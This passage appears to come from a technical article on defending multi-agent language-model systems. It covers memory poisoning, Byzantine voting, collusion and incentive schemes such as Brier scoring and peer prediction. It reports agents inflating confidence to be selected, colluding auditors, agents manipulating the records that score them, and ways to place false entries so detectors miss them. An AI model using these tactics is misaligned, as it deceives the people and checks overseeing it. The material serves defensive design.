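Meng and colleagues tested EquiMem with teams of six agents, all running on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The four benchmarks covered questions that need several documents (HotpotQA), questions about long conversations (LoCoMo), household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). They ran each benchmark with three debate systems and four memory designs, making 48 combinations.

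The researchers compared EquiMem with a simple instruction to use memory safely, a language model that grades each entry, and a filter that removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. For vector memories, they also compared it with A-MemGuard, which checks for consensus among the agents' reasoning paths.

EquiMem beat the next-best method in all 48 combinations, by 1.6 to 15.4 points. In one HotpotQA combination, its accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 44.5% for A-MemGuard and 33.6% for the simple instruction. EquiMem added less than 4% to the running time, while the grading model added 52% to 60%. In a further test with two other models, the paper's table shows the text filter ahead of EquiMem in 2 of 16 comparisons, although the paper reports that EquiMem came first in all of them.

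The researchers then made one, two or three of the six agents adversarial. In one attack, contributors planted false entries. In the other, auditors colluded by submitting unhelpful searches, much as the contracts agent does in the example. EquiMem lost 2% to 5% of its normal performance with one adversary and 9% to 16% with three. The grading model and the text filter lost 19% to 35% with three adversaries and often did worse than agents with no memory.

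These tests favour EquiMem in some ways. They leave out A-MemGuard, which was often the strongest competitor. The script for planting entries ensures that each one gets past the grading model and the text filter, but doesn't do the same for EquiMem. For vector memories, it puts the entry near the crowded centre of the store, where the detection signal is strongest, and for graph memories it picks a link that should fail the path check. An attacker who knew the formula could choose a spot where the signal is weaker. When half the agents are adversarial and one of them is the contributor, three of the five auditors are still honest.

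### What the theorems cover

Meng and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, but this is true of every finite game, and the three bad outcomes are equilibria too. Their main theorem bounds the gap between the best possible entry and the one that EquiMem's rules lead to:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{C_1}{1+\kappa} + C_2\,|\rho^* - \rho^*_{\text{opt}}| + \frac{C_3}{\sqrt{b}}$$

$\kappa$ is the correlation between how detectable an entry is and how badly it scores, $\rho^*$ is the threshold, $\rho^*_{\text{opt}}$ is the ideal threshold, and $b$ is the number of auditors. According to the theorem, the gap disappears as $\kappa$ and $b$ grow without limit and the threshold approaches the ideal. But a correlation can't exceed 1, and the paper elsewhere sets $\kappa$ to exactly 1, so the first term never falls below $C_1/2$. The third term comes from a result about independent samples, but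 auditors that are copies of one model may well search for the same things. The paper gives no values for the constants, so a designer can't calculate the bound for a real store.

A larger problem is that the "best possible entry" in the theorem is the one that best fits existing memory. Meng and colleagues define fit as $2\rho - 1$, which is the score on a different scale. Even a complete proof would therefore show only that accepted entries score well, not that they are true.

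### Surprising evidence and old errors

In the supplier example, the entry that says B delivers on time scores 0.49 whether it is a lie or an accurate report that B has fixed its problems. EquiMem would therefore often mark down surprising true evidence, particularly when it bears on what the other agents are searching for. It can also reject a true entry because of its wording. In one of the paper's examples, the store already held the link "apple, located in, fridge", and EquiMem rejected "apple, inside, fridge" because it hadn't yet learned that the two relations go together. That entry was redundant, but EquiMem could also reject a new fact expressed in unfamiliar terms.

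If the store already contains an error, a correction scores worse than another entry that agrees with the error, because the correction changes search results more. Shared habits among the auditors make this problem worse. In another of the paper's examples, a conversation implied that Alice worked in Boston, but most of the auditors searched for her job in New York, which the underlying model associates with new jobs. A false entry placing the job in New York matched those searches, scored 0.70 and entered the store.

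A biased agent would do best to write early. Almost any entry scores close to 1 in a nearly empty store, and EquiMem provisionally accepts at least the first 30 updates while it collects scores for its threshold. The threshold then tends to rise, because only entries that score at or above the median join the list used to calculate the next median. This makes later corrections harder to add than the early errors were.

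EquiMem's measurements could still help decide which entries to check. An entry that changes many searches is either an important discovery or a serious error, so the store could hold it back and compare it with an outside source instead of rejecting it. A company that introduces EquiMem to an existing store should check the most widely read entries first.

### Choosing controls by type of entry

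The right control depends on the kind of claim an entry makes. Instructions need the strictest rule, because one bad instruction can affect every later job. They can also be hard to recognise. *SMSR* (2026) points out that agents treat retrieved memories as examples to follow, so a note about how someone handled one case can work as an instruction for the next. If it isn't clear which row of the table an entry belongs in, the company should apply the stricter control.

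| Type of entry | Example | What the store should require | Cost to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | "B delivered 67% of orders on time" | Any agent may write it, with a link to the source. A program or another agent checks the source before the entry becomes shared. Corrections replace old versions but don't erase them. | A short delay, and facts without an accessible source stay private |
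| Judgement | "B seems more committed" | Each agent records its own view before reading the others'. The store then shows all of them, with each author's stake and the evidence for and against. Nobody rejects a view for disagreeing with the rest. | More to read, and disagreements stay open |
| Instruction | "Ignore delays of under two days" | Agents may propose it, but only a named person can approve it. It has an owner and an expiry date. | Agents wait for approval, and the approver can be wrong |
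| Intermediate result | A half-finished total of B's costs | It stays in the agent's private store until another agent needs it. The agent then shares it with the inputs and method, so that others can recompute it, and the store deletes it after the job. | Agents may repeat each other's work |

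## Combining outputs so that a few agents cannot steer the result

Controls on entries don't stop an agent from submitting a false vote or estimate. In the earlier vote between suppliers A and B, one biased ballot raised B's chances from 50% to 71% even when nobody read the biased agent's notes. The aggregation rule determines how much damage a false output can do.

### Byzantine agreement

Computer scientists call an agent *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way, including sending false values to disrupt agreement. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals around a city must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some may be traitors. A solution must ensure that all honest receivers end up using the same value and that, if the sender is honest, this is the value it sent.

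Three agents can't reliably reach agreement by private message if one of them is Byzantine. Suppose the deliveries agent in the supplier team recommends "A" to the prices agent, but the contracts agent reports that the deliveries agent told it "B". The prices agent can't tell whether the deliveries agent sent two different messages or the contracts agent is lying.

With four agents, the three honest ones can agree on a value even if the fourth lies. The sender messages the other three, each of them passes what it received to the other two, and each then uses the majority of its three copies. If a dishonest sender sends A, A and B, all three receivers end up with two As and one B, so they all use A. If the sender is honest and one receiver lies, the other two still have two true copies each, so they use the true value.

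In general, $N$ agents can reach agreement despite $B$ Byzantine ones only if

$$N \ge 3B + 1$$

This means four agents for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three. The result assumes that every agent can message every other, that messages arrive unaltered, and that receivers know who sent each message and can detect a missing one. To detect a missing message, an agent must know when to stop waiting, which requires a known maximum delay and roughly synchronised clocks. If agents can also sign messages with unforgeable signatures, this minimum no longer applies, because a sender that signs two conflicting messages exposes itself.

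The theorem promises that a suitable algorithm exists. It doesn't promise that agents with a prompt to "reach consensus" will follow that algorithm.

A shared store makes the problem easier if every agent reads the same unalterable entries, because a writer then can't tell each reader something different. A writer can still do so if the agents use separate mailboxes, or if it can change an entry between two reads. The company can prevent this by having all agents read one fixed version of the store before they vote. If a trusted script then counts the votes, the agents don't need to agree among themselves.

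A few agents can still steer a close vote. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from its own protocol. Eight honest agents judged a claim and split 5–3 in favour of "insufficient evidence". Two Byzantine agents then voted "supported", which made it 5–5, and the published tie-break rule chose "supported". The protocol certified this result, even though two Byzantine agents out of ten is well within the number it is designed to tolerate.

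Xu, Ounis and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote, which reduced the share of rounds that ended in a decision by at most two percentage points. A stricter rule would require a lead of more than $B$ votes, so that the winner is also ahead among the honest agents alone. But this lets Byzantine agents block close decisions, so the designer should choose a fallback that none of those agents would prefer, such as sending the case to a person.

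### Trimming extreme values

When agents share numbers, the software can limit what Byzantine agents can do by removing the $B$ lowest and $B$ highest values and averaging the rest. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues introduced this simple filter in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986).

Suppose seven agents estimate supplier B's delivery time in days. Five honest agents say 10, 11, 12, 12 and 13, and two Byzantine agents say 50. The plain mean is 22.6. With $B = 2$, the filter removes 10, 11 and both 50s, leaving 12, 12 and 13, which have a mean of 12.3.

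The filter works because any value above the highest honest one must come from a Byzantine agent. There are at most $B$ of these, so removing the $B$ highest values removes them all, and the same holds at the low end. The remaining values lie within the range of the honest values. The two Byzantine agents can still move the result anywhere between 11.0 and 12.3 by reporting very high or very low numbers, but no further.

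If the agents must agree by themselves, they can repeat the exchange. Dolev and colleagues prove that when agents combine the values with a particular kind of average, the spread of the honest values at least halves each round. This requires $N \ge 3B + 1$ and a limit on delays. Without a limit, their method needs more than $5B$ agents, or at least 11 in this example. Language-model agents can take very different amounts of time to answer, so a designer who wants the lower minimum has to set a deadline and count late agents as faulty.

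The filter can't correct an error that the honest agents share. Suppose they have all read a false entry saying that customs checks add ten days to B's deliveries:

| Case | Values | Plain mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Byzantine agents say 50 | 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 50, 50 | 22.6 | 12.3 |
| Same, but the honest agents believed the false entry | 20, 21, 22, 22, 23, 50, 50 | 29.7 | 22.3 |
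| All seven are honest, five believed the entry and two checked the source | 12, 12, 20, 21, 22, 22, 23 | 18.9 | 21.0 |

In the second row, the filter works as intended, but the error of ten days remains. One false entry causes about as much error as two Byzantine agents caused in the plain mean. In the last row, the filter makes the result worse because it discards the two agents that checked.

This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees only a result within the range of the honest agents' starting values. Lamport and colleagues describe the same limit for computers that share a faulty sensor: their method can make every processor use the same reading, but that reading may be meaningless. They therefore recommend several separate sensors for important inputs. The equivalent for agents is to base the estimates on separately obtained sources.

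### What happened when language models tried to agree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, running on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, could agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. In each round, each agent proposed a number, explained it and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if the agents stopped within 50 rounds, all the honest agents held the same number, and at least one of them had started with it.

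In 600 runs without any Byzantine agents, only 41.6% succeeded. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs, against 15.8% for the smaller one. It also did better when the prompt didn't mention that Byzantine agents might exist (75.4% against 59.1%), so warning agents about Byzantine agents can lower the success rate when there are none.

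Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each number. Even one sharply reduced the success rate. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely stopped on an invalid result. This is weak evidence about whether an agent could steer a group towards a chosen number, because the Byzantine agents were told to prevent agreement, and a timeout counted as a win for them. They also had to send everyone the same message, whereas the generals' problem is hard because traitors can send different messages to different generals.

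*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested the trimming filter on a similar task. The experiments used 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and added varying numbers of Byzantine agents, with 30 trials per setting in the main experiment. Software removed the extreme proposals before each honest agent saw the rest. Groups agreed in nearly every trial with the filter, but without it they often failed to agree, even when $N$ was well above $3B + 1$.

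In a smaller test at temperature 0.5 with two Byzantine agents, agreement was 100% over 10 trials with the filter, up from 10% without it. The size of this increase is uncertain because agreement without the filter ranged from 20% to 70% in the paper's other tests of the same case, and ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 70%.

The attack was also easy to filter. The Byzantine agents had instructions to push towards the top or bottom of the range, where trimming is certain to catch them, and they didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler agent could propose values inside the honest range.

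Even with no Byzantine agents, filtering out six values from each end raised agreement from 60% to 100%. Part of the filter's benefit therefore seems to come from showing every agent a narrower range of numbers. The test also suggests that a designer who knows only an upper limit on $B$ can safely use that limit in place of $B$, at least when the honest values are close together.

All three models in these two studies are small, and the larger Qwen model did much better than the smaller one, so the failure rates probably don't apply to current frontier models. Neither task had a right answer, so the results only show whether agents agree. For numerical outputs, a designer can avoid the problem by having ordinary code calculate the trimmed mean instead of asking agents to negotiate.

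### Filtering text answers

Text has no highest or lowest value to remove. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, replace the order of the numbers with each reader's own judgement:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It reads the answers of the agents it is connected to and scores those too.
3. It discards up to $F$ answers, starting with the lowest, but only ones that score below its own.
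4. It revises its answer using the rest, and the process repeats.

An earlier method relied on each agent's self-reported confidence, which a Byzantine agent can overstate. Lee and colleagues compared that method with the new filter, using four honest GPT-5.6-sol agents and three Byzantine agents that always claimed full confidence. On problems from a mathematics competition, the honest majority was right 93.3% of the time after six rounds with the filter and 10% with self-reported confidence.

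However, the four honest agents had all answered every problem correctly before they communicated, so taking the most common of the seven initial answers would have been right every time. That would have needed only seven model calls, while the filter needs 91 for seven agents and six rounds.

Communication helped more when some honest agents were weak. On 500 mathematics problems, with one Byzantine agent in seven, the weak agents' accuracy rose from 42–44% to 55–60%, depending on which agents were connected, and the strong agents' accuracy from 68% to 71–72%.

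The method guarantees that if at most $F$ of the agents a reader hears from are unreliable, every answer the reader keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the reader assigns the scores, so an overconfident reader can discard the right answers and keep its own mistake. The Byzantine agents in these tests only repeated answers from a weak model, so the results don't show how the method would handle an argument written to win a high score.

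Another option is to discard answers that differ too much from the rest. Xu, Ounis and colleagues found that this fails for free-text reasoning, because honest agents' explanations differ more from one another than from a well-made false one. In their tests, 90% of the most evasive attacks fell within the allowed distance. A tighter output format reduced the differences between honest answers about 20-fold without changing how far the attacks were from them, so the filter could separate the two. Designers who plan to compare answers by similarity should therefore ask for short, structured fields.

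### Weighting votes by how agents predict one another

Majority voting treats all agents as equally reliable. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, show how to do better when they aren't. If agents make independent errors and an agent picks the right one of $K$ options with probability $x$, the best weight for its vote is

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

With two options, an agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. A team with one 90% agent and two 60% agents should always follow the 90% agent, which makes the team right 90% of the time, compared with 79% under majority voting. If all the agents are equally accurate, majority voting is the best rule.

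These weights require past questions with known answers. When there are none, Ai and colleagues use how well each agent's answer predicts the others'. They estimate this from past answers, without asking the agents. An older rule for human crowds picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than such predictions imply. For language models, this rule did worse than majority voting, so Ai and colleagues reverse it. They calculate what each agent's vote would have predicted if the agent had voted differently, and pick the answer that exceeds this prediction by the most. They also use the predictions to estimate each agent's accuracy, and then apply the weights above.

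With four models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the estimated weights gave 90.4% accuracy and majority voting gave 89.3%. On the questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, accuracy was 24.8% with the estimated weights and 17.2% with majority voting. The best single model scored 91.0% on the full test, but nobody could have identified it without the correct answers.

No agent in these experiments tried to manipulate the result, and the reversed rule has a weakness that colluding agents could exploit. When four agents split two against two on a yes-or-no question, the formula always picks the answer of the pair that has agreed more often in the past. This makes sense if errors are independent, because accurate agents then agree often. But two colluders that always vote alike agree 100% of the time, while two independent agents that are each right 90% of the time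 agree only 82% of the time, so the colluders would win every such tie.

Weighting agents by their accuracy on questions with known answers avoids this, but an agent could answer those questions honestly and vote falsely only on decisions it has a stake in.

### Voting before or after discussion

All these rules work better when agents make separate errors, and shared reading makes their errors more alike. *Who Convinced Whom?* measures this by converting a group of three agents into an equivalent number of independent voters:

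$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents being right. At $\rho = 0$, three agents count as three voters, and at $\rho = 1$ they count as one. The study used three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters and compared debate with a control in which agents reconsidered their answers without seeing the others'. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, 12 rounds of debate left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 voters, while the control left 1.70 to 2.10.

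Three rounds of debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point over a vote on the initial answers, and for one of the models the gain could have been due to chance. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than in the control. An auditor should therefore give a unanimous vote much less weight if it was taken after discussion than if it was taken before.

Individual agents can vote more accurately without making the group more accurate. In *POIROT* (2026), agents voted on which part of a system had caused a failure. In one test, when agents read one another's self-assessments before voting, the share of individual votes that were exactly right rose from 20% to 36%. The group's accuracy didn't improve, because unanimous votes became three times as common and the agents no longer corrected one another's mistakes.

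Theory doesn't settle which order is better. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models debate as leaving an agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged from round to round, so majority voting produces most of the gain. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with another model, in which debate can beat the initial vote under certain conditions. The first model's result depends on a symmetry assumption, that an agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it hears from. If agents with good evidence persuade others more often than agents with bad evidence do, the assumption fails and debate can help. In Mansuri and colleagues' model, for example, discussion can correct an initial wrong majority when the withholding rate is below a critical value.

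The best experimental evidence for discussion comes from Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They had three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchange short messages in a chat and asked them to reach consensus. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar, reviewed research papers, looked for sabotage in records of an agent's work, and forecast World Cup results. On all four tasks, the consensus was more accurate than the average of the models' initial answers. The consensus forecasts were about as accurate as a betting market's.

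Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested groups of three copies of one model on two tasks, and the groups gained nothing from discussion. The most accurate single model beat the mixed group on three of the four tasks, but it wasn't the same model each time. No agent in the study had a reason to mislead the others.

Discussion sometimes can't improve on voting, as in the supplier example. Three independent votes are right 78.4% of the time, and sharing all the evidence honestly and weighing it perfectly would give the same accuracy, because each vote already reveals everything the agent knows. Discussion is useful when a vote leaves out something the others need. In the evacuation task described earlier, knowing that the river is high matters only to someone who also knows that a dam is about to release water.

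A designer should therefore count the votes agents cast before reading what the others share when each agent has enough evidence to answer alone, when the agents are copies of one model, or when one of them may have a stake in the result. Votes after discussion are better when the evidence is divided among the agents and they can check what they are told. Using different models also helps.

The supplier team has reasons to do both, since its agents search different documents and one of them may gain from B. The company can record each agent's vote before the agents read the notes file, then have them read it and vote again. If both counts favour the same supplier, reading the notes hasn't changed the outcome. If the counts favour different suppliers, the company should find out which entry changed the votes and check it against its source before accepting the second result.

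*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests using an intervention to test votes that depend on others, and giving less weight to those that change. Here, the company could hide the influential entry and rerun the second vote. It should discount the votes that switch back, but only if the entry fails the source check, because an agent that changes its mind after reading a true and important fact is using the notes file as intended.

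## Rewarding agents for accurate reports

An aggregation rule limits the damage a false report can do. A designer can also try to remove the incentive to report falsely by rewarding agents according to how accurate their reports turn out to be.

### The Brier score

Suppose an agent submits a finding and reports a probability $r$ that it is correct. Someone later checks the finding and records $y = 1$ if it is correct and $y = 0$ if it isn't. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is

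$$S(r, y) = 1 - (r - y)^2$$

If the agent believes that the finding is correct with probability $q$, its expected score is $1 - q(1-q) - (r-q)^2$. The report $r$ affects only the last term, so the agent does best by reporting $r = q$. A payment rule is called a *proper scoring rule* if an agent with no other stake does best by reporting the probability it believes.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. Under the score $1 - |r - y|$, an agent that believes an event is 70% likely expects 0.58 if it reports 70% and 0.70 if it reports 100%. Under the Brier score, it expects 0.79 if it reports 70% and 0.70 if it reports 100%.

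### When a report also decides who is selected

Many systems use reported confidence to decide whose contribution to use, and this gives agents another stake. Suppose selection is worth $b$ to an agent, the Brier score has weight $\eta$, and the agent has to raise its report by $d$ to be selected. It gains $b$ and loses $\eta d^2$ in expected score, so exaggerating pays whenever

$$b > \eta d^2$$

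With $b = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, an agent gains from any exaggeration of up to about 0.32 that gets it selected. Raising $\eta$ to 10 lowers this limit to 0.1, and raising it to 100 lowers it to about 0.03. No finite $\eta$ removes the incentive to exaggerate, because an agent just below the cutoff needs only a tiny exaggeration to be selected, so it loses almost nothing and still receives the benefit of 0.1.

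In the experiment from *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* described earlier, six agents competed for two places on each of 200 web-search questions. When selection was the only reward, agents raised their confidence by 0.218, and 95.8% of those starting below the cutoff crossed it. Adding a Brier score to the reward reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of those starting below the cutoff still crossed it.

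### Audited Pivot Scoring

The same paper proposes a payment rule called Audited Pivot Scoring. Suppose the supplier team's summary has room for one finding, and software picks the one with the highest reported probability of being correct. The deliveries agent believes its finding is correct with probability 0.6, the prices agent 0.7 and the contracts agent 0.5. A correct finding in the summary is worth 1. Each agent receives

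$$T_i = -G_i - P_i + \frac{z_i}{\epsilon_i}\left[x_i y_i + \eta S(r_i, y_i)\right]$$

- $G_i$ is the benefit that agent $i$ gets from the selection. Subtracting it means that the agent gains nothing just from being chosen.
- $P_i$ is a charge for displacing others, called the pivot charge. It equals the value, judged by the other agents' reports, that they lose because agent $i$ takes part.
- $z_i$ is 1 if the software audits the finding, which it does with probability $\epsilon_i$, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $\epsilon_i$ keeps the average payment the same at any audit rate. The audits must be random, ignore the reports and include findings that were not selected.
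- $x_i y_i$ pays the selected agent if its finding is correct. Here $x_i$ is 1 for the selected agent and 0 for the others.
- $\eta S(r_i, y_i)$ is the Brier score. Without it, an agent would have no reason to prefer an honest report to any other that led to the same selection.

If everyone is honest, the software selects the prices agent. If the deliveries agent inflates its report to 0.8, it wins the place, with these expected results for $\eta = 1$:

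| Deliveries agent | Reports 0.6 | Reports 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit after cancellation | 0 | 0 |
| Payment for a correct finding | 0 | 0.60 |
| Charge for displacing the prices agent | 0 | −0.70 |
| Brier score | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Total | 0.76 | 0.62 |

By lying, the agent loses 0.1 before the score penalty, the same amount the team loses by using a finding that is 60% likely to be correct instead of one that is 70% likely. The score penalty increases the agent's loss by another 0.04.

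A simpler rule, based on work by Craig Boutilier in 2011, keeps only the cancelled benefit and the audited score. Agents also do best by reporting honestly under this *compensated score*, but the penalty for a small lie is lower. If the deliveries agent reports 0.71 to overtake the prices agent, it loses about 0.01 under the compensated score and 0.11 under Audited Pivot Scoring. The larger penalty matters if agents miscalculate.

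### How the two rules compared

The researchers gave the same six agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report without marking the best one. The agents then chose their own reports:

| | Brier score only | Compensated score | Audited Pivot Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between report and original belief | 0.325 | **0.007** | 0.014 |
| Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | **0.8%** |
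| Average squared error of reports | 0.729 | 0.412 | **0.403** |
| Questions with the same selection as honest reports | 0% | **92.5%** | 85.5% |

The simpler rule kept reports closer to beliefs and led to the right selection more often. The full mechanism had slightly lower squared error, and slightly fewer agents crossed the cutoff under it. Under the Brier score alone, more agents crossed the cutoff with the calculation tool than without it, so helping agents calculate can make a flawed payment rule worse. The researchers didn't test either of the better rules without the tool, so it is unclear whether agents would have responded to the formulas alone.

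The full mechanism's advantage appeared in simulations where software chose the reports and made errors in calculating payoffs. Those errors changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under the compensated score and 11.2% under Audited Pivot Scoring. The compensated score did about as well overall only when its weight was eight times higher, which also makes payments far more variable.

Both rules depend on knowing how much agents gain from selection. When the simulated platform misjudged this by 5%, the selection matched the honest one in 46.5% of cases under the full mechanism and about 15% under the simpler one. In the supplier example, the company can't cancel an agent's private interest in supplier B that it doesn't know about. A hidden benefit of more than about 0.11 would make it worthwhile for the deliveries agent to report 0.71.

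Rare audits also make payments erratic. At an audit rate of 10%, the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full auditing, and more than half of the rounds had no audit.

The guarantee doesn't cover collusion. If the deliveries agent lowers its report from 0.6 to 0.5, the prices agent's charge falls by 0.1, while the deliveries agent loses only 0.01 in expected score. The two could share the gain. The theory also assumes each finding is fixed before the agent reports its confidence, so an agent could still search only for evidence that favours B.

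### Letting agents bet on their forecasts

In a *wagering mechanism*, each agent reports a forecast and stakes an amount on it. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) describes a standard version that pays each agent its stake times the difference between its score and the stake-weighted average score. If two agents each stake 1 and score 0.9 and 0.5, the first gains 0.2 and the second loses 0.2. An agent that expects to beat the average should stake as much as it can, and any other agent should stake nothing. The stakes therefore don't show how much better one agent expects to be than another.

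Luo and colleagues change the payout to

$$w_i\,(s_i - b_{-i} - c\,w_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the stake, $s_i$ the agent's score, $b_{-i}$ a benchmark based only on the other agents, and $c$ a constant that makes large stakes expensive. An agent that expects to beat the benchmark by $A$ does best by staking $A/(2c)$, or nothing if $A$ is negative. With $c = 0.5$, an expected advantage of 0.2 leads to a stake of 0.2. The system then combines the forecasts, using the stakes as weights.

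In one test, four copies of a medical model answered questions about research papers, but only one copy received the relevant abstract for each question. The weighted forecasts were right 87.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for equally weighted forecasts. A central method that had access to every model's internal state reached 87.8%. No agent in the test had a reason to manipulate the result.

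When the benchmark is the other agents' average score, an agent that knows their forecasts can sometimes make a guaranteed profit, even if it knows nothing about the question. Suppose the other two agents have equal stakes and forecast 20% and 80%. Their average Brier score is 0.66 whatever happens, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.75, so a small bet on 50% is sure to profit. Luo and colleagues' second version instead uses the score of the others' average forecast as the benchmark. That average is also 50% here, so the guaranteed profit disappears.

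Wagers are also vulnerable to agents that gain from influence. If an agent gets an extra benefit $v$ for each unit it stakes, its best stake becomes $(A+v)/(2c)$. With $v = 0.3$, an agent that expects to fall 0.1 short of the benchmark stakes 0.2, the same as an honest agent that expects to beat it by 0.2.

### Keeping agents away from the answer key

All these rules need a check that the agents can't influence. Suppose the deliveries agent forecasts whether B's next delivery will be on time and also keeps the log used to score the forecast. The true chance of an on-time delivery is 50%. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, shows that if the agent reports 50% plus $\varepsilon$ and raises the chance of an "on time" record by the same amount, its expected Brier score rises by $\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it gains 0.04 although the deliveries haven't changed.

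Larger payments may not help. Let $m$ be the least that an honest report earns over a false one under an independent check, $D$ the most the agent can gain outside the payment system by lying, and $L$ the range of possible payments. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the largest difference between the probabilities of the recorded answers and those from an independent check. If the designer multiplies all payments by $c$, honesty is guaranteed to pay when

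$$c\,(m - 2L\varepsilon) > D$$

With $m = 0.3$, $L = 1$, $D = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, payments more than five times as large are enough. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the bracket is negative, so no multiplier satisfies the condition, and larger payments can increase the reward for manipulation. Using an independent record in a random half of cases lowers $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 again, provided the agent can't predict or influence which cases those are.

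### Peer prediction

When there is no known correct answer to check a report against, *peer prediction* scores the report by how well it predicts another agent's report. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that honest reporting is an equilibrium under their assumptions, but that other equilibria, in which reports carry no information, can give agents rewards at least as high.

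A simple version gives two agents a reward of 1 each if they name the same supplier. In the earlier voting example, each agent's private evidence is right 70% of the time. If one agent's evidence favours A, the other's does too with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. When the other agent is honest, an honest report therefore earns 0.58 on average, compared with 0.42 for a false one. But if both agents always say B, they earn 1 every time.

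Later versions subtract the agreement expected by chance, which they estimate by comparing reports on different questions. This removes the reward for always saying B, but not the reward for copying the same entry:

| What both agents report | Agreement | Agreement above chance | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own evidence | 58% | 8 points | 70% |
| Always B | 100% | 0 points | 50% |
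| A shared entry that names A or B at random | 100% | 50 points | 50% |
| A shared entry that always names the worse supplier | 100% | 50 points | 0% |

The agents in the last row may believe their reports. If both have read the same corrupted entry, they score far better than agents that rely on separate evidence, even though they are always wrong. Colluders can get the same score without a shared entry by agreeing on a rule in advance, such as choosing A whenever the question's file number is even.

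Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem applies to every payment rule that uses only the agents' reports and doesn't require the designer to know how the evidence is distributed. Once agents also share an irrelevant signal, no such rule can guarantee that honesty is the best-paying equilibrium. If honest work also takes effort, every such rule has cases in which all the agents would earn more by reporting the irrelevant signal.

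People have exploited this. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which online workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers whose pay didn't depend on their answers were more truthful. Gao and colleagues cite other studies in which people reported truthfully, so the evidence is mixed.

Gao and colleagues recommend checking random reports against a trusted source and giving fixed pay for the rest. Suppose a checked report earns 1 if it matches an accurate check, and reading the evidence costs the agent 0.05. An honest report matches 70% of the time and a copied random entry matches 50% of the time, so checking just over 25% of reports makes honest work the best choice, whatever the other agents do. They also show that replacing the fixed pay with peer prediction never lowers the number of checks needed under the peer-prediction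 rules they examined.

Peer prediction is more useful when agents' evidence is independent. Suppose 21 agents vote, each with independent evidence that is right 70% of the time. If the company pays all of them when the group is right, voting honestly instead of falsely raises an agent's chance of payment by only about one percentage point, because a single vote rarely decides the result. If the company instead uses peer prediction and pays each agent for matching the majority of the other 20, voting honestly raises that chance by about 37 points. Della Penna proves that as such a group grows, the incentive from any bounded payment based on the shared result shrinks towards zero, while the incentive from matching the others does not.

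*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. An "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model scores well if its answer makes the first model's answer easier to predict. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. The retraining restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the direct judgements of a seven-billion-parameter model worked less well.

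These conditions suited the method, because only one of the four models that supplied answers had instructions to deceive, and the theory covers a single agent that deviates while the others are honest. The theory doesn't cover collusion. It also assumes that each agent's answer comes from its own private information, which is not the case if all the agents read the same corrupted store.

### What counts as a payment for a language model

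If an outside company supplies an agent, the reward can be money, and the company can adjust the agent to earn more. A model itself has no use for money, so the designer has to decide what the reward changes.

The payoff may be only a number in the prompt, in which case the model has to understand the payment rule and try to maximise the payoff during that run. Even with the tool that listed every payoff, agents chose a highest-paying report in only 78% to 94% of cases, depending on the rule. Small mistakes still leave an agent's report close to its belief. Under Audited Pivot Scoring with $\eta = 1$, an agent whose expected payoff is within 0.01 of the maximum reports a probability within 0.1 of its belief.

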